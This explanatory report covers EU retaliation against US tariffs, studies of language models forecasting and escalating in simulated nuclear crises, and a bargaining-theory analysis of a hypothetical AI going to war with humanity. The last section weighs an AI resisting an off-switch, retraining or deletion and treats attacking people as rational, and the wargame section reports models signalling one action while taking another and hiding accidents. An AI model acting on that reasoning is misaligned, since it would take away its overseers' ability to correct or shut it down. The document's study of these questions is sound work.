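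In January 2026, when the suspension was about to run out, Trump threatened new tariffs on eight European countries, six of them in the EU. Unless there was a deal for the United States to buy Greenland, a Danish territory, the tariffs would start at 10% on 1 February and rise to 25% in June. EU leaders discussed using their strongest trade weapon, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, and the European Parliament stopped work on ratifying the 2025 deal. Trump dropped the threat after meeting NATO's secretary general, according to Ramsay's *EU to suspend planned counter-tariffs on $109 billion of U.S. goods*. The EU then extended the suspension for another six months.

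The member states gave final approval to their side of the deal on 25 June, before Trump's 4 July deadline, as The Straits Times' *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline* (2026) reports. On 30 July the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1893* (2026) suspended the €93 billion package again, this time with no end date.

That last change matters to anyone predicting retaliation. In January, the EU's tariffs would have started within a week of Trump's if the EU had done nothing, because the suspension expired on 7 February. Now the EU will retaliate only if it makes a new decision, though the European Commission stresses in *EU extends suspension of EU rebalancing measures against the United States* (2026) that it can reactivate the package at any time.

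Unlike the EU, China matched the new American tariffs within days of their announcement in April 2025, and it kept raising its own rate until it reached 125%, against an American rate of 145%. In May, China cut its rate to 10% and the United States cut its rate to 30%, both for 90 days. Retaliation did not get China better terms than the EU, whose goods faced a general American tariff of 10% at the time.

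### Who has to agree

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 654/2014* (2014), the Commission submits tariff countermeasures to a committee of national representatives. The committee decides by qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 member countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Without a qualified majority for or against the countermeasures, the Commission cannot adopt them, but it can take the proposal to an appeal committee.

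On appeal, by contrast, a deadlock lets the Commission go ahead. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) allows it to act unless a qualified majority votes against. The Commission could therefore impose countermeasures that fewer than half of the members supported, though it would be reluctant to.

The Anti-Coercion Instrument is harder to use. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy, and it allows restrictions on services and investment as well as goods. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), the Commission first examines the case, normally for up to four months. The Council, where national governments sit, then has eight to ten weeks to decide by qualified majority whether coercion has taken place. If the Council finds coercion, the Commission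 must try to negotiate before it proposes a response, and that response goes through the same committee procedure as ordinary countermeasures.

If the Council deadlocks, it makes no finding of coercion and the process ends. Germany, France and Italy have almost half of the EU's population, so those three and any fourth country can block a finding. Opponents of ordinary countermeasures would need 15 countries with 65% of the population to stop them for good.

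The instrument is also slow. WilmerHale's *The EU Anti-Coercion Regulation* (2024) reports that Bernd Lange, who steered the law through the European Parliament, expected the first measures about six months after an investigation began. Trump's Greenland tariffs were due to start within weeks. Member states had also considered using the instrument in July 2025, when it was nicknamed the "Trade Bazooka" (Crowell & Moring, *EU Adopts the Largest Ever Trade Countermeasures Against the U.S*, 2025).

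Both laws limit how severe retaliation can be. Countermeasures must be roughly equivalent to the harm they answer, and a response to coercion may not exceed the injury. An attacker can therefore work out the most it can lose from the EU's formal response. If a tariff brings the attacker 5 and injures the EU by 4, retaliation that takes the full 4 from the attacker still leaves it 1 ahead, so even certain retaliation wouldn't deter it.

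### A coalition of four

Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, models a coalition that votes on retaliation. Aambø works at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and had in mind allies that might jointly own nuclear weapons, but the model is general. After a real attack, member i votes to retaliate with probability pᵢ. If there was no attack, or somebody else carried it out, the member still votes to retaliate with probability qᵢ. Each vote has a weight wᵢ, and the coalition retaliates when the weights of the votes in favour add up to at least a threshold τ. Two probabilities describe any such rule:

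R(τ) = P(weighted votes in favour ≥ τ, given an attack)

F(τ) = P(weighted votes in favour ≥ τ, given no attack).

R has its earlier meaning, and F is the chance of retaliating by mistake. With n equal votes and the same p for every member,

R(τ) = Σ (n choose k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from τ to n,

and F(τ) has the same form with q in place of p. The table uses four members with p at 0.8 and q at 0.1.

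| Votes needed | Retaliation after an attack, R | Mistaken retaliation, F | R − F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.052 | **0.92** |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.004 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.0001 | 0.41 |

If the attacker's gain B equals its loss C, it attacks when R is below 0.5. It therefore attacks only under the unanimity rule, even though each member is 80% likely to vote for retaliation.

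Aambø compared seven ways of weighting four votes under 14 sets of probabilities. Equal votes did best on average at telling attacks from false alarms, and giving one member the whole decision did worst. Aambø likens the single decision-maker to NATO's arrangement, in which the country that owns the nuclear weapons controls their use. Unequal weights did better in some cases where the members with more weight also had better judgement. When the single decision-maker had worse judgement than the other members, it did worse than a coin toss.

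With equal votes, the best threshold was usually two out of four. Aambø calls this majority rule, although by the paper's own definition a majority of four is three. The result also depends on the score, R − F, which treats a missed retaliation and a mistaken one as equally bad. In the table, three votes become better than two if a mistaken retaliation is weighted more than about three times as heavily as a missed one. A nuclear alliance would surely give mistaken retaliation more weight than that.

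Trade disputes rarely involve mistakes about the culprit, because everyone knows who imposed a tariff. But the EU can retaliate against a threat that the United States is about to drop. If the EU had reactivated its suspended tariffs as soon as Trump made the Greenland threat in January 2026, it would have done this, because Trump dropped the threat before the American tariffs were due to start.

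The model assumes that members judge independently, which Aambø admits is highly unlikely. Governments share intelligence and talk before they vote. Suppose that half the time all four follow one shared judgement, with the same chances of being right or wrong as before, and half the time they vote independently. Under unanimity, R rises from 0.41 to 0.60, which is enough to deter the attacker. But F also rises, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 20, because one shared error now produces four wrong votes.

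Aambø also assumes that members vote for retaliation only if they want it. But EU governments had a reason to vote for measures they hoped never to use, because an approved list would give the Commission more leverage in the talks. The Irish government's *Tánaiste supports EU rebalancing measures* both backed the €93 billion package and pressed for a deal. An attacker that assumed all 26 governments voting in favour were ready for a trade war would have overestimated R.

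### Winning over some of the members

An attacker can also try to lower R by treating some members better than others, much as Bruges did with Cologne. Suppose the attacker cuts p from 0.8 to 0.4 for two of the four members, by exempting goods they export or threatening goods they care about. If retaliation takes three votes, R falls from 0.82 to 0.46 and the attack becomes profitable. If it takes two, R is still 0.85, and cutting p to 0.4 for all four members would lower R only to 0.52, which would still deter the attacker.

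The attacker gains little from splitting the coalition here. With B and C both at 1 and R at 0.46, the attack is worth 0.08 on average, so the attacker comes out ahead only if it gives up less than that in inducements.

The Council's vote on coercion resembles the three-vote rule, because the EU cannot use the Anti-Coercion Instrument without a large majority in favour. The appeal committee's vote on ordinary countermeasures resembles the two-vote rule, under which retaliation goes ahead unless three of the four object. An attacker who offers inducements to some governments could therefore block the Anti-Coercion Instrument but not ordinary countermeasures.

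In March 2025 Trump threatened a 200% tariff on European wine and spirits if the EU taxed American whiskey, a threat that fell mainly on a few countries, including France and Ireland. EY's *EU publishes countermeasures against US tariffs while suspending implementation* points out that the EU left bourbon off its April list, although it had taxed it in 2018. The July list included bourbon again, despite what Euronews' *EU member states adopt retaliatory hit list in response to US tariffs* (2025) calls intense lobbying by France and Ireland. The pressure changed what was on the first list, but both lists still won a majority.

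The Greenland threat singled out countries more openly, and it seems to have backfired. EU leaders discussed using their strongest measure, even though most members would have escaped the tariff and, by the logic of dividing a coalition, should have had little reason to help. Many may have thought that if the United States demanded one member's territory, it could later make a demand on another.

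### What retaliation would have cost

Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, told the European Parliament in March 2025 that an American tariff of 25% on European goods would reduce growth in the euro area by an estimated 0.3 percentage points in the first year. The estimated loss rose to about 0.5 points if the EU raised its own tariffs in reply, because European firms and households would pay more for American goods.

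On those figures, retaliating makes sense only if it is likely enough to make the United States withdraw. Let u be the chance that it does, and suppose withdrawal reduces the loss to zero. The expected loss from retaliating is then 0.5 × (1 − u), which is below 0.3 when u is above 40%.

A partial concession by the attacker raises the chance of withdrawal needed to justify retaliation. If the harm is proportional to the tariff, a deal at 15% instead of 25% cuts the loss from accepting to 0.18 points, and retaliation is better only if the chance of withdrawal is above 64%. An attacker that threatens a high tariff and settles for a moderate one can therefore avoid retaliation that the original threat would have provoked. The calculation covers one year of growth and ignores any effect on later threats, which in reputation models is the main reason to fight.

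The United States had less to lose. The goods in the €93 billion package were worth about $109 billion a year, or 0.4% of American output, and tariffs of up to 30% would have stopped only part of that trade. The harm would have fallen mainly on a few industries, such as aircraft, cars and bourbon, whose owners and workers might have put pressure on the government. That pressure is hard to measure, but it may have been a larger part of C than the lost output.

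### Why the EU held back

The evidence is mixed on whether divided interests among the 27 member states kept the EU from carrying out its retaliation. France and Ireland worried about drinks and Hungary opposed both packages, yet 26 governments voted for retaliation twice. Those votes would have prevented an attack in Aambø's model, where a successful vote leads automatically to retaliation. In the EU, they led to another decision, on whether to let the measures start. The committee of member states also backed the indefinite suspension in July 2026, so division can't fully explain the outcome unless the governments agreed in public but disagreed about whether to carry out the retaliation.

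European governments relied on American forces in NATO and on American weapons for Ukraine, and fear of losing both may also have held back retaliation in 2025. Trump's meeting with NATO's secretary general shows that tariffs and security were part of the same negotiation over Greenland, but it doesn't show that this fear had prevented retaliation the year before. Dependence alone doesn't rule out retaliation, since Canada, which depends on American protection at least as much, imposed its own tariffs in March 2025, although it withdrew most of them that September.

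The economic cost of retaliating is the explanation that best fits the timing. The EU prepared its largest package when it faced a 30% tariff and suspended it when the rate fell to 15%. Olof Gill, a Commission spokesman, said in January 2026 that the EU would always prefer diplomacy to "a spiral of measures and countermeasures". Officials would rather cite economic prudence than military weakness, so their statements don't settle the question. But the cost would have been reason enough not to retaliate even if the EU had been united and able to defend itself.

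Comparing the EU with China can't distinguish between these explanations. China has a single government, doesn't rely on American protection, and controls minerals that American manufacturers need, so under any of the three explanations it would be readier to retaliate than the EU.

### Predicting the next response

On 25 November 2026, the White House proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods after an eight-month investigation into excess manufacturing capacity (NewsIreland.EU, *US threatens EU with new tariffs*, 2026). The proposal covers 14 economies, including China, and had not taken effect two days later (People's Daily Online, *When 'overcapacity' bites back, European Commission starts crying foul*, 2026). Gill rejects the investigation's finding and says the EU expects any new tariff, combined with existing duties, to stay within the 15% ceiling of the 2025 deal (ABC Color, *Bruselas "toma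 nota" de nuevos aranceles de EE.UU*, 2026). On 1 December, Euronews' *EU-US trade deal under pressure as steel tariffs hit 50%* (2026) still treated EU retaliation as an open question.

An attacker that forecasts from the record would see that the EU has prepared or discussed retaliation three times since the start of 2025 without retaliating. If it started from an even prior worth two observations, like the level-1 attacker in the earlier example, it would estimate R at 1/5, or 0.2. If it also counted 2018, when the EU did tax American goods in response to steel tariffs, its estimate would be 2/6, or 0.33. With either estimate, an attacker whose gain and loss were equal would have reason to attack.

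The record is less reassuring for an attacker than those numbers suggest. The United States paused most of its tariffs in April 2025, halved the threatened rate in July and dropped the Greenland tariffs altogether. The EU held back each time after the United States had at least partly retreated, so we don't know what it would have done if the United States had carried out its threats in full. The exception is steel and aluminium, where the tariffs stayed and the EU still suspended its countermeasures. The EU would probably also hold back if a new tariff stayed within the 15% ceiling. Euronews' *EU set to bow to fresh US tariffs after current regime lapses* (July 2026) predicted that the EU would accept replacements for tariffs that were about to expire. Adding 15% on top of the existing duties would break the deal for which the EU gave up its countermeasures, and these cases give little guidance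 on how the EU would respond to that.

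## Language models in simulated nuclear crises: how well AI agents predict an enemy's response

Governments rarely record what they expect an enemy to do next, so historians usually have to infer it, as with the Argentine junta. Researchers can make an AI system write down its forecast before every move. Payne (2026) did this in *AI Arms and Influence*, where three language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, played against one another in simulated nuclear crises. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Their forecasts were reasonable on most turns, but some of the worst errors came in the last turns of games with a deadline.

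### How the game worked

Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. One side, State Alpha, had 1,944 nuclear warheads and a small army, while the other, State Beta, had 347 warheads and a much larger army. Depending on the scenario, the two states competed over something such as a mineral deposit or the loyalty of allies.

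On each turn, a model first assessed the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own forecasting skill. It then predicted one action by the opponent and stated its confidence. Finally, it chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at once and saw each other's signals only after the turn ended, so a model had to base its forecast mainly on the opponent's record. The game showed the last five turns of that record and kept major betrayals visible for longer.

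The models chose from 30 actions. They saw only descriptions, but Payne gave each action a number to measure escalation.

| Value | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic protests, sanctions and conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear warnings, demonstrations and threats |
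| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes on military targets |
| 850 and 950 | Threats of a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities, and a final warning |
| 1000 | All-out nuclear war |

The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Any nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that moved it one to three steps up the escalation ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

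### How accurate the forecasts were

| Model | Average error, in points | Average bias | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

A positive bias means opponents escalated further than the model expected. Payne presents the average errors in the main text as results from games without a deadline, but in the appendix as results from all the games. The appendix is probably right, because the total given there is about 650 forecasts. With two players, the 329 turns across all the games would produce 658 forecasts, while the games without a deadline would have produced only about 390.

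An error of 85 points is large, because all of conventional conflict fits between 3 and 100. A model that predicted border incursions (50) when the enemy struck deep inside the model's territory (90) is still within 50 points. Near the top of the ladder, neighbouring steps can be more than 100 points apart, so a prediction that is off by one step can count as a big error.

The averages don't prove that Claude was the best forecaster, since the models faced different opponents. GPT-5.2's figure includes about 80 forecasts from its game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without either side going beyond a nuclear warning. If its average error in that game were 30 points, its average in its other games would be about 124. Payne also doesn't compare the models with a simple rule, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action, so it's hard to tell how much skill the averages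 reflect.

Some of the error was unavoidable because accidents changed 46 of the roughly 658 actions, and no forecaster could have known which. If each accident added 150 points to a forecast's error, accidents account for about 10 points of the overall average error.

In the attack condition, an agent that underestimates retaliation attacks too often. In these games, though, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents and was the most restrained model when there was no deadline. Gemini overestimated its opponents and was more aggressive, and Payne thinks it may have been responding to threats it perceived. This would fit the experiments in which people rarely struck first unless they had something to fear. But Claude had almost no bias and crossed the 450-point threshold in more games than either of the other models, so three models are too few to establish a pattern.

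Payne also found that Claude's signals were reliable only for its milder actions. When Claude took an action below 200 points, it matched its signal 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500 points, it matched its signal 27% of the time and went further 70% of the time. Payne faults the opponents for not adapting to this pattern, but the figures group Claude's moves by the action it took, which an opponent learned only afterwards. Large actions are also more likely to exceed their signals, whoever takes them. To adapt, an opponent would have needed to know how often Claude exceeded each signal it gave.

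### What changed when there was a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline in the scenario and could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and if nobody had won by then, the side with more territory won. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
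| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

With a deadline, GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% to 75%, and its average action rose from 78 points to 200. It had usually held back without one, even while losing ground. In a contest over minerals, it used a nuclear weapon on the last turn and won. It had reasoned that it was behind, had no later turn in which to recover, and would certainly lose unless it took that risk.

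The attack condition predicts this when holding back leads to a loss. In the earlier example, the threshold rose from 0.2 to 0.5 once holding back meant losing 3. An attacker that expects retaliation with a probability of 0.4 would therefore hold back early in the game and attack at the end, without changing its estimate.

The games are few, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been spread at random across its twelve games against other models, the probability that none came in the four games without a deadline would be about 3%. Against Claude, it lost all three games without a deadline and won all three with one.

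The deadline's effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the scenario. In one deadline scenario, both sides learned that the enemy was preparing a nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, defeat meant the destruction of the regime, and the models were told they must consider all options. GPT-5.2 may have reacted to those stakes as well as to the deadline. The contest over minerals is better evidence that the deadline mattered because its stakes were lower. Payne also mentions early rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 still held back. Running every scenario both with and without a deadline would show how much the deadline itself mattered.

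GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war (1000) in two games, but only because accidents escalated the actions it had chosen. It had chosen a final warning (950) in one game and a series of battlefield strikes (725) in the other. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war, on the fourth turn of a first-strike game.

### Predicting a strike from a record of restraint

The final warning that became an all-out war came on the fifth turn of a first-strike game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini. GPT-5.2 often threatened stronger action than it took. Gemini wrote that this behaviour "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", but then forecast a nuclear threat (350), well short of such a strike. Payne concludes that Gemini recognised the danger but could not include it in its forecast.

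Gemini's forecast was more accurate than the outcome suggests. GPT-5.2's final warning was still a threat, so Gemini correctly predicted that GPT-5.2 would not choose an attack, but it badly underestimated how far GPT-5.2 would go.

Gemini's error in the regime-survival game is clearer. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional offensive. Gemini noted this mismatch and predicted all-out conventional war (100) on turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose multiple nuclear strikes (725), so the forecast was 625 points too low, not counting the accident that followed.

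Claude made a similar mistake on turn 11 of a 12-turn game, when it had a large lead. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakness. Claude mentioned that desperation might change GPT-5.2's behavior, but it forecast only a nuclear demonstration (250). GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities (850) and won.

A forecaster can go wrong by treating all past turns as equally informative. If an opponent has held back for 18 turns, the estimate used earlier for a target's past responses, with an even prior worth two observations, gives a 1/20, or 5%, chance of a strike on the next turn. That estimate may not hold for the final turn, because the record contains only ordinary turns.

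Now suppose the forecaster starts with a 70% chance that the opponent will always hold back and a 30% chance that it will hold back until the deadline and then strike if it is losing. Both kinds of opponent behave identically for the first 18 turns, so by Bayes' rule those turns leave the 30% unchanged. An agent that attacks only when the estimate is below 20% would attack on the first estimate but hold back on this one.

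The last turn is different because players no longer have a reputation to protect, as in Selten's chain-store paradox. Axelrod's warning about quiet periods also applies here.

The format of the forecast may explain some of the mistake. Payne asked for one action and a confidence level of high, medium or low. Suppose Gemini had assigned a 70% chance to a nuclear threat (350) and a 30% chance to a final warning (950). Naming the threat would give an average error of 180 points, while naming the average of the two, 530, would give 252. A model can therefore give a severe action a substantial probability and still minimize its average error by naming the milder one. The probabilities matter more than the single best guess when deciding whether to attack, so a better test would ask for the probabilities.

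This defence doesn't work as well for the regime-survival game, in which Gemini called the threats a bluff and proposed to call it.

### Why threats and strikes rarely made opponents back down

At least one side crossed the 450-point threshold in 95% of the games. Claude crossed it in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Payne describes these figures as rates of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon use, but they seem to include the two threats at 850 and 950. Payne notes three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the true rate of use may be somewhat lower.

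Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions that were followed by another turn. These actions included warnings and demonstrations as well as strikes. For actions at or above 450, the rate is 18% in the paper's text but 14% (4 out of 28) in an appendix table. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, gives 25% as the rate after tactical nuclear use, which may be why press accounts differ.

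With only 28 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 33%. The count also leaves out strikes that ended the game, because the opponent had no next turn. Those strikes may have been the most successful.

The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and opponents de-escalated after only 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats but often took much milder actions than it had threatened.

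An attacker that expected most opponents to stand firm could still do well by escalating, because the game gave territory to whoever escalated further. Nuclear combat destroyed military forces, but the score had no separate penalty for dead civilians or ruined cities. If an attack gains 5 without retaliation and loses 1 with it, attacking gains on average whenever the probability of retaliation is below 5/6. The models may therefore have predicted their opponents' responses correctly and attacked anyway.

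The scoring may also explain why no model ever chose any of the eight concessions. The closest any model came was returning its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7% of choices. Payne suggests that training may make models unable to give in, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. But conceding while the opponent escalated would have lost territory, and in several scenarios the models were told that backing down would bring further defeats. Their refusal to concede in this game is therefore weak evidence that they would never concede in others.

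Accidents made de-escalation harder. They occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the instructions suggested considering this. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. An agent that hides an accident to look dangerous may face the same retaliation as if it had meant to attack.

### Models, goals or wording

Two studies from 2024 had already found escalation by earlier models. Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of invented nations. In a policy brief for Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, they described the resulting escalation as hard to predict. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were more common in that study, but most models occasionally produced violent or nuclear escalation. Lamparth and colleagues compared teams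 simulated by language models with teams of national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their choices.

A more recent game produced a different result. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in which AI players set their own goals and could propose any move. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when Red received the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

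League and Dawson suspect that a game's goals may cause the escalation that others attribute to the models. But they ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in its goals and in letting players invent moves. Their choice of model may also have affected the results. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the available moves separately.

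*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) suggests that models escalate because of the texts they are trained on. Published work on nuclear strategy discusses threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on others believing they would use them, while the doubts they express in private rarely reach a training set. This is a plausible explanation of why models escalate at all, but it can't by itself explain why the same model, GPT-5.2, held back in one set of games and attacked in another.

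Panda and Reddie also object to using games between models to study human war. They argue that wargames are meant to study how people decide, while these games produce data about language models. That is a good reason not to use Payne's 14% or 25% to estimate how governments would respond. But an attacker facing an opponent that relies on AI would need to know how the AI behaves. League and Dawson make a similar point, since they expect people and AI systems to make future decisions together.

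The largest set of evidence comes from a benchmark by Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to advise governments in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They created 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences to the scenarios. They gave each prompt to every model five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

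In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of answers. They recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. This seems to contradict Payne's finding that 95% of games involved nuclear use, especially since both studies tested GPT-5.2.

Part of the difference arises because the benchmark counts single answers, while Payne's study counts whole games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision independently had a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the highest rate for any model in the benchmark, about 45% of games would involve it. The remaining gap may be due to Payne's scoring rule, the deadlines, or the pressure of an opponent that hits back. Payne also appears to count some threats as nuclear use, which may add to the gap. The benchmark asks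 a single question with no opponent and no later turns, so it can't show which of these matters most.

Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of wording by adding sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible. For GPT-5.2, the version that mentioned a strategic strike raised the rate of nuclear threats and use by 4.2 percentage points, and no model's rate rose by more than 8.3 points. Changing which country the models advised had a larger effect. Across the models, the rate was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies.

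The language a model reasons in can also affect its choice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a crisis in which the first nine rounds are fixed and a model chooses only the tenth move. Because the history is always the same, any consistent difference between the language versions comes from the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

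Models also differ in how far they escalate. In Payne's alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to 850 within 16 turns of playing each other, GPT-5.2 and Claude reached 575, and two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without passing 125. All three games had the same rules, so the scoring alone can't explain the escalation. In the benchmark's escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs of models gave significantly different answers.

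The studies suggest that a game's goals and rules strongly affect whether models escalate, and that some models respond to them much more than others. Adding sentences about danger seems to matter less. These findings are tentative, because League and Dawson ran few games and Payne never varied the goals separately from other conditions. Developers have also released newer models since Payne's tournament, so its results may no longer describe the models that governments would use.

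### Using a copy of the opponent

An attacker that knew which AI model advised its target could run a copy of that model to see how it responds, but a single run would be a poor guide. The models tested in NDM Bench gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of the escalation prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) therefore recommends repeating every prompt.

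Suppose the target's AI adviser recommends retaliation in 40% of runs. If the attacker runs a copy once and uses the answer as its forecast, it will correctly predict the adviser's recommendation 52% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). Running the copy a thousand times gives a good estimate of the 40%, which is more useful for the decision. An attacker that will attack only if the chance of retaliation is below 20% would hold back, even though most runs recommend against retaliating. Adversarial risk analysis samples in the same way, but from guesses about what the target wants instead of from a copy of its adviser.

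Repeating the test can't correct a mistake in how the attacker set it up. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. A copy of the target's model would need the target's instructions, goals and deadline, which an attacker would rarely know. Even then, the target's officials might reject the model's advice.

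## An AI system deciding whether to attack people: the bargaining model of war

No AI system has gone to war with people, so this section considers a hypothetical future system that is roughly as capable as people and whose aims conflict with theirs. In Payne's simulated crises, territory went to whichever side escalated further. Real opponents can also negotiate, so an attacker has to compare what it expects from fighting with the best terms it could get without a fight.

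Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, built the bargaining model of war on this comparison. War destroys things that both sides want, so both would be better off if they could agree beforehand on the division that the war would have produced. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides didn't settle, not just that each expected to gain from fighting.

Suppose an AI and humanity dispute resources worth 1 in total. The AI would win them all with probability p, and a war would cost the AI c₁ and people c₂. Fighting is worth p − c₁ to the AI, so it prefers any larger share to war. Fighting is worth 1 − p − c₂ to people, so they would rather concede any share below p + c₂ than fight. Both sides prefer a settlement that gives the AI a share x if

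p − c₁ < x < p + c₂.

With p at 0.3, c₁ at 0.1 and c₂ at 0.2, the range runs from 0.2 to 0.5. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so there is always a settlement that both sides prefer to war. An AI that controls nothing would gain 0.2 on average by attacking, so it meets the attack condition. But it would do better to accept 0.3 if people offered it.

### How a settlement can fail

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational opponents might still fight. One is private information that neither side can safely share. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan couldn't correct the Russians by describing its strength, because they had no reason to believe it, and revealing its plans would have made the plans less likely to work.

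In the example, suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.6 and people put the AI's chance at 0.1. The AI wants more than 0.5 and people will concede less than 0.3, so they can't agree. The two sides can't settle when their estimates differ by more than the combined costs of war.

The other reason is a commitment problem, in which one side would later have reason to break the agreement. A large first-strike advantage can cause this problem. If the AI wins half the time when it strikes first and a tenth of the time when people do, it needs a share of more than 0.4 to keep the peace, but people would attack rather than concede more than 0.3. Fearon doubts that this alone often causes wars, since the European powers of 1914 had lived in peace with the same weapons. A smaller advantage narrows the range of agreements both sides would accept and makes other problems harder to solve.

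A side that is growing stronger also has trouble making believable promises, because it will be able to demand more later. The same problem arises when a concession would make the side receiving it stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more.

Goldstein (2025) argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that both problems would be unusually severe between people and AI. Nobody can convert an AI's score on an ability test into its chance of winning a war, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. The two sides may also analyse the same evidence differently. Some people may struggle to take an AI seriously as an opponent and so think they are certain to win. In the example, they would concede less than 0.2, and the AI would want more than that.

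As Goldstein acknowledges, difficulty in estimating p doesn't by itself cause war, because both sides may be wrong in the same way. Larger losses from fighting also leave more room for disagreement. If each side would lose 0.3 by fighting, their estimates would have to differ by more than 0.6 to rule out a settlement.

Goldstein's argument about commitment is stronger, because an AI's power could rise suddenly if developers trained it on more data or it improved itself. Some of the most likely disputes would also be about power, since an AI would be weaker in every later negotiation if it accepted an off-switch and stronger if it won the right to improve itself.

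Goldstein also expects such a war to be hard to limit. Human enemies have sometimes spared each other's cities or stopped at a coastline because each side had something similar to lose. An AI may have no civilians or territory, and its data centres may be inside human cities. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. A side that fights without limits against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the enemy gets nothing. With these payoffs, restraint is better only if the other side is more than 50% likely to be restrained too.

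### A game in which both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply game theory to current law. Under current law, an AI is its owner's property, so a company can delete or retrain a system whose aims differ from the company's, and the state will enforce that decision. Salib and Goldstein count deletion, retraining and total control as attacks on the AI because they stop it from pursuing its goals, and they count anything an AI does that stops people from pursuing their goals as an attack on people. The table lists the AI's payoff first.

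| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Whatever people do, the AI gets more by attacking, and the same is true for people. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

The result holds only if a one-sided attack is worth more than peace. If such an attack were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, each side would attack only if it thought the other was likely to, as in the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) likewise argues that writers on AI risk have neglected the possibility that an AI would attack because it saw people as a threat to its existence.

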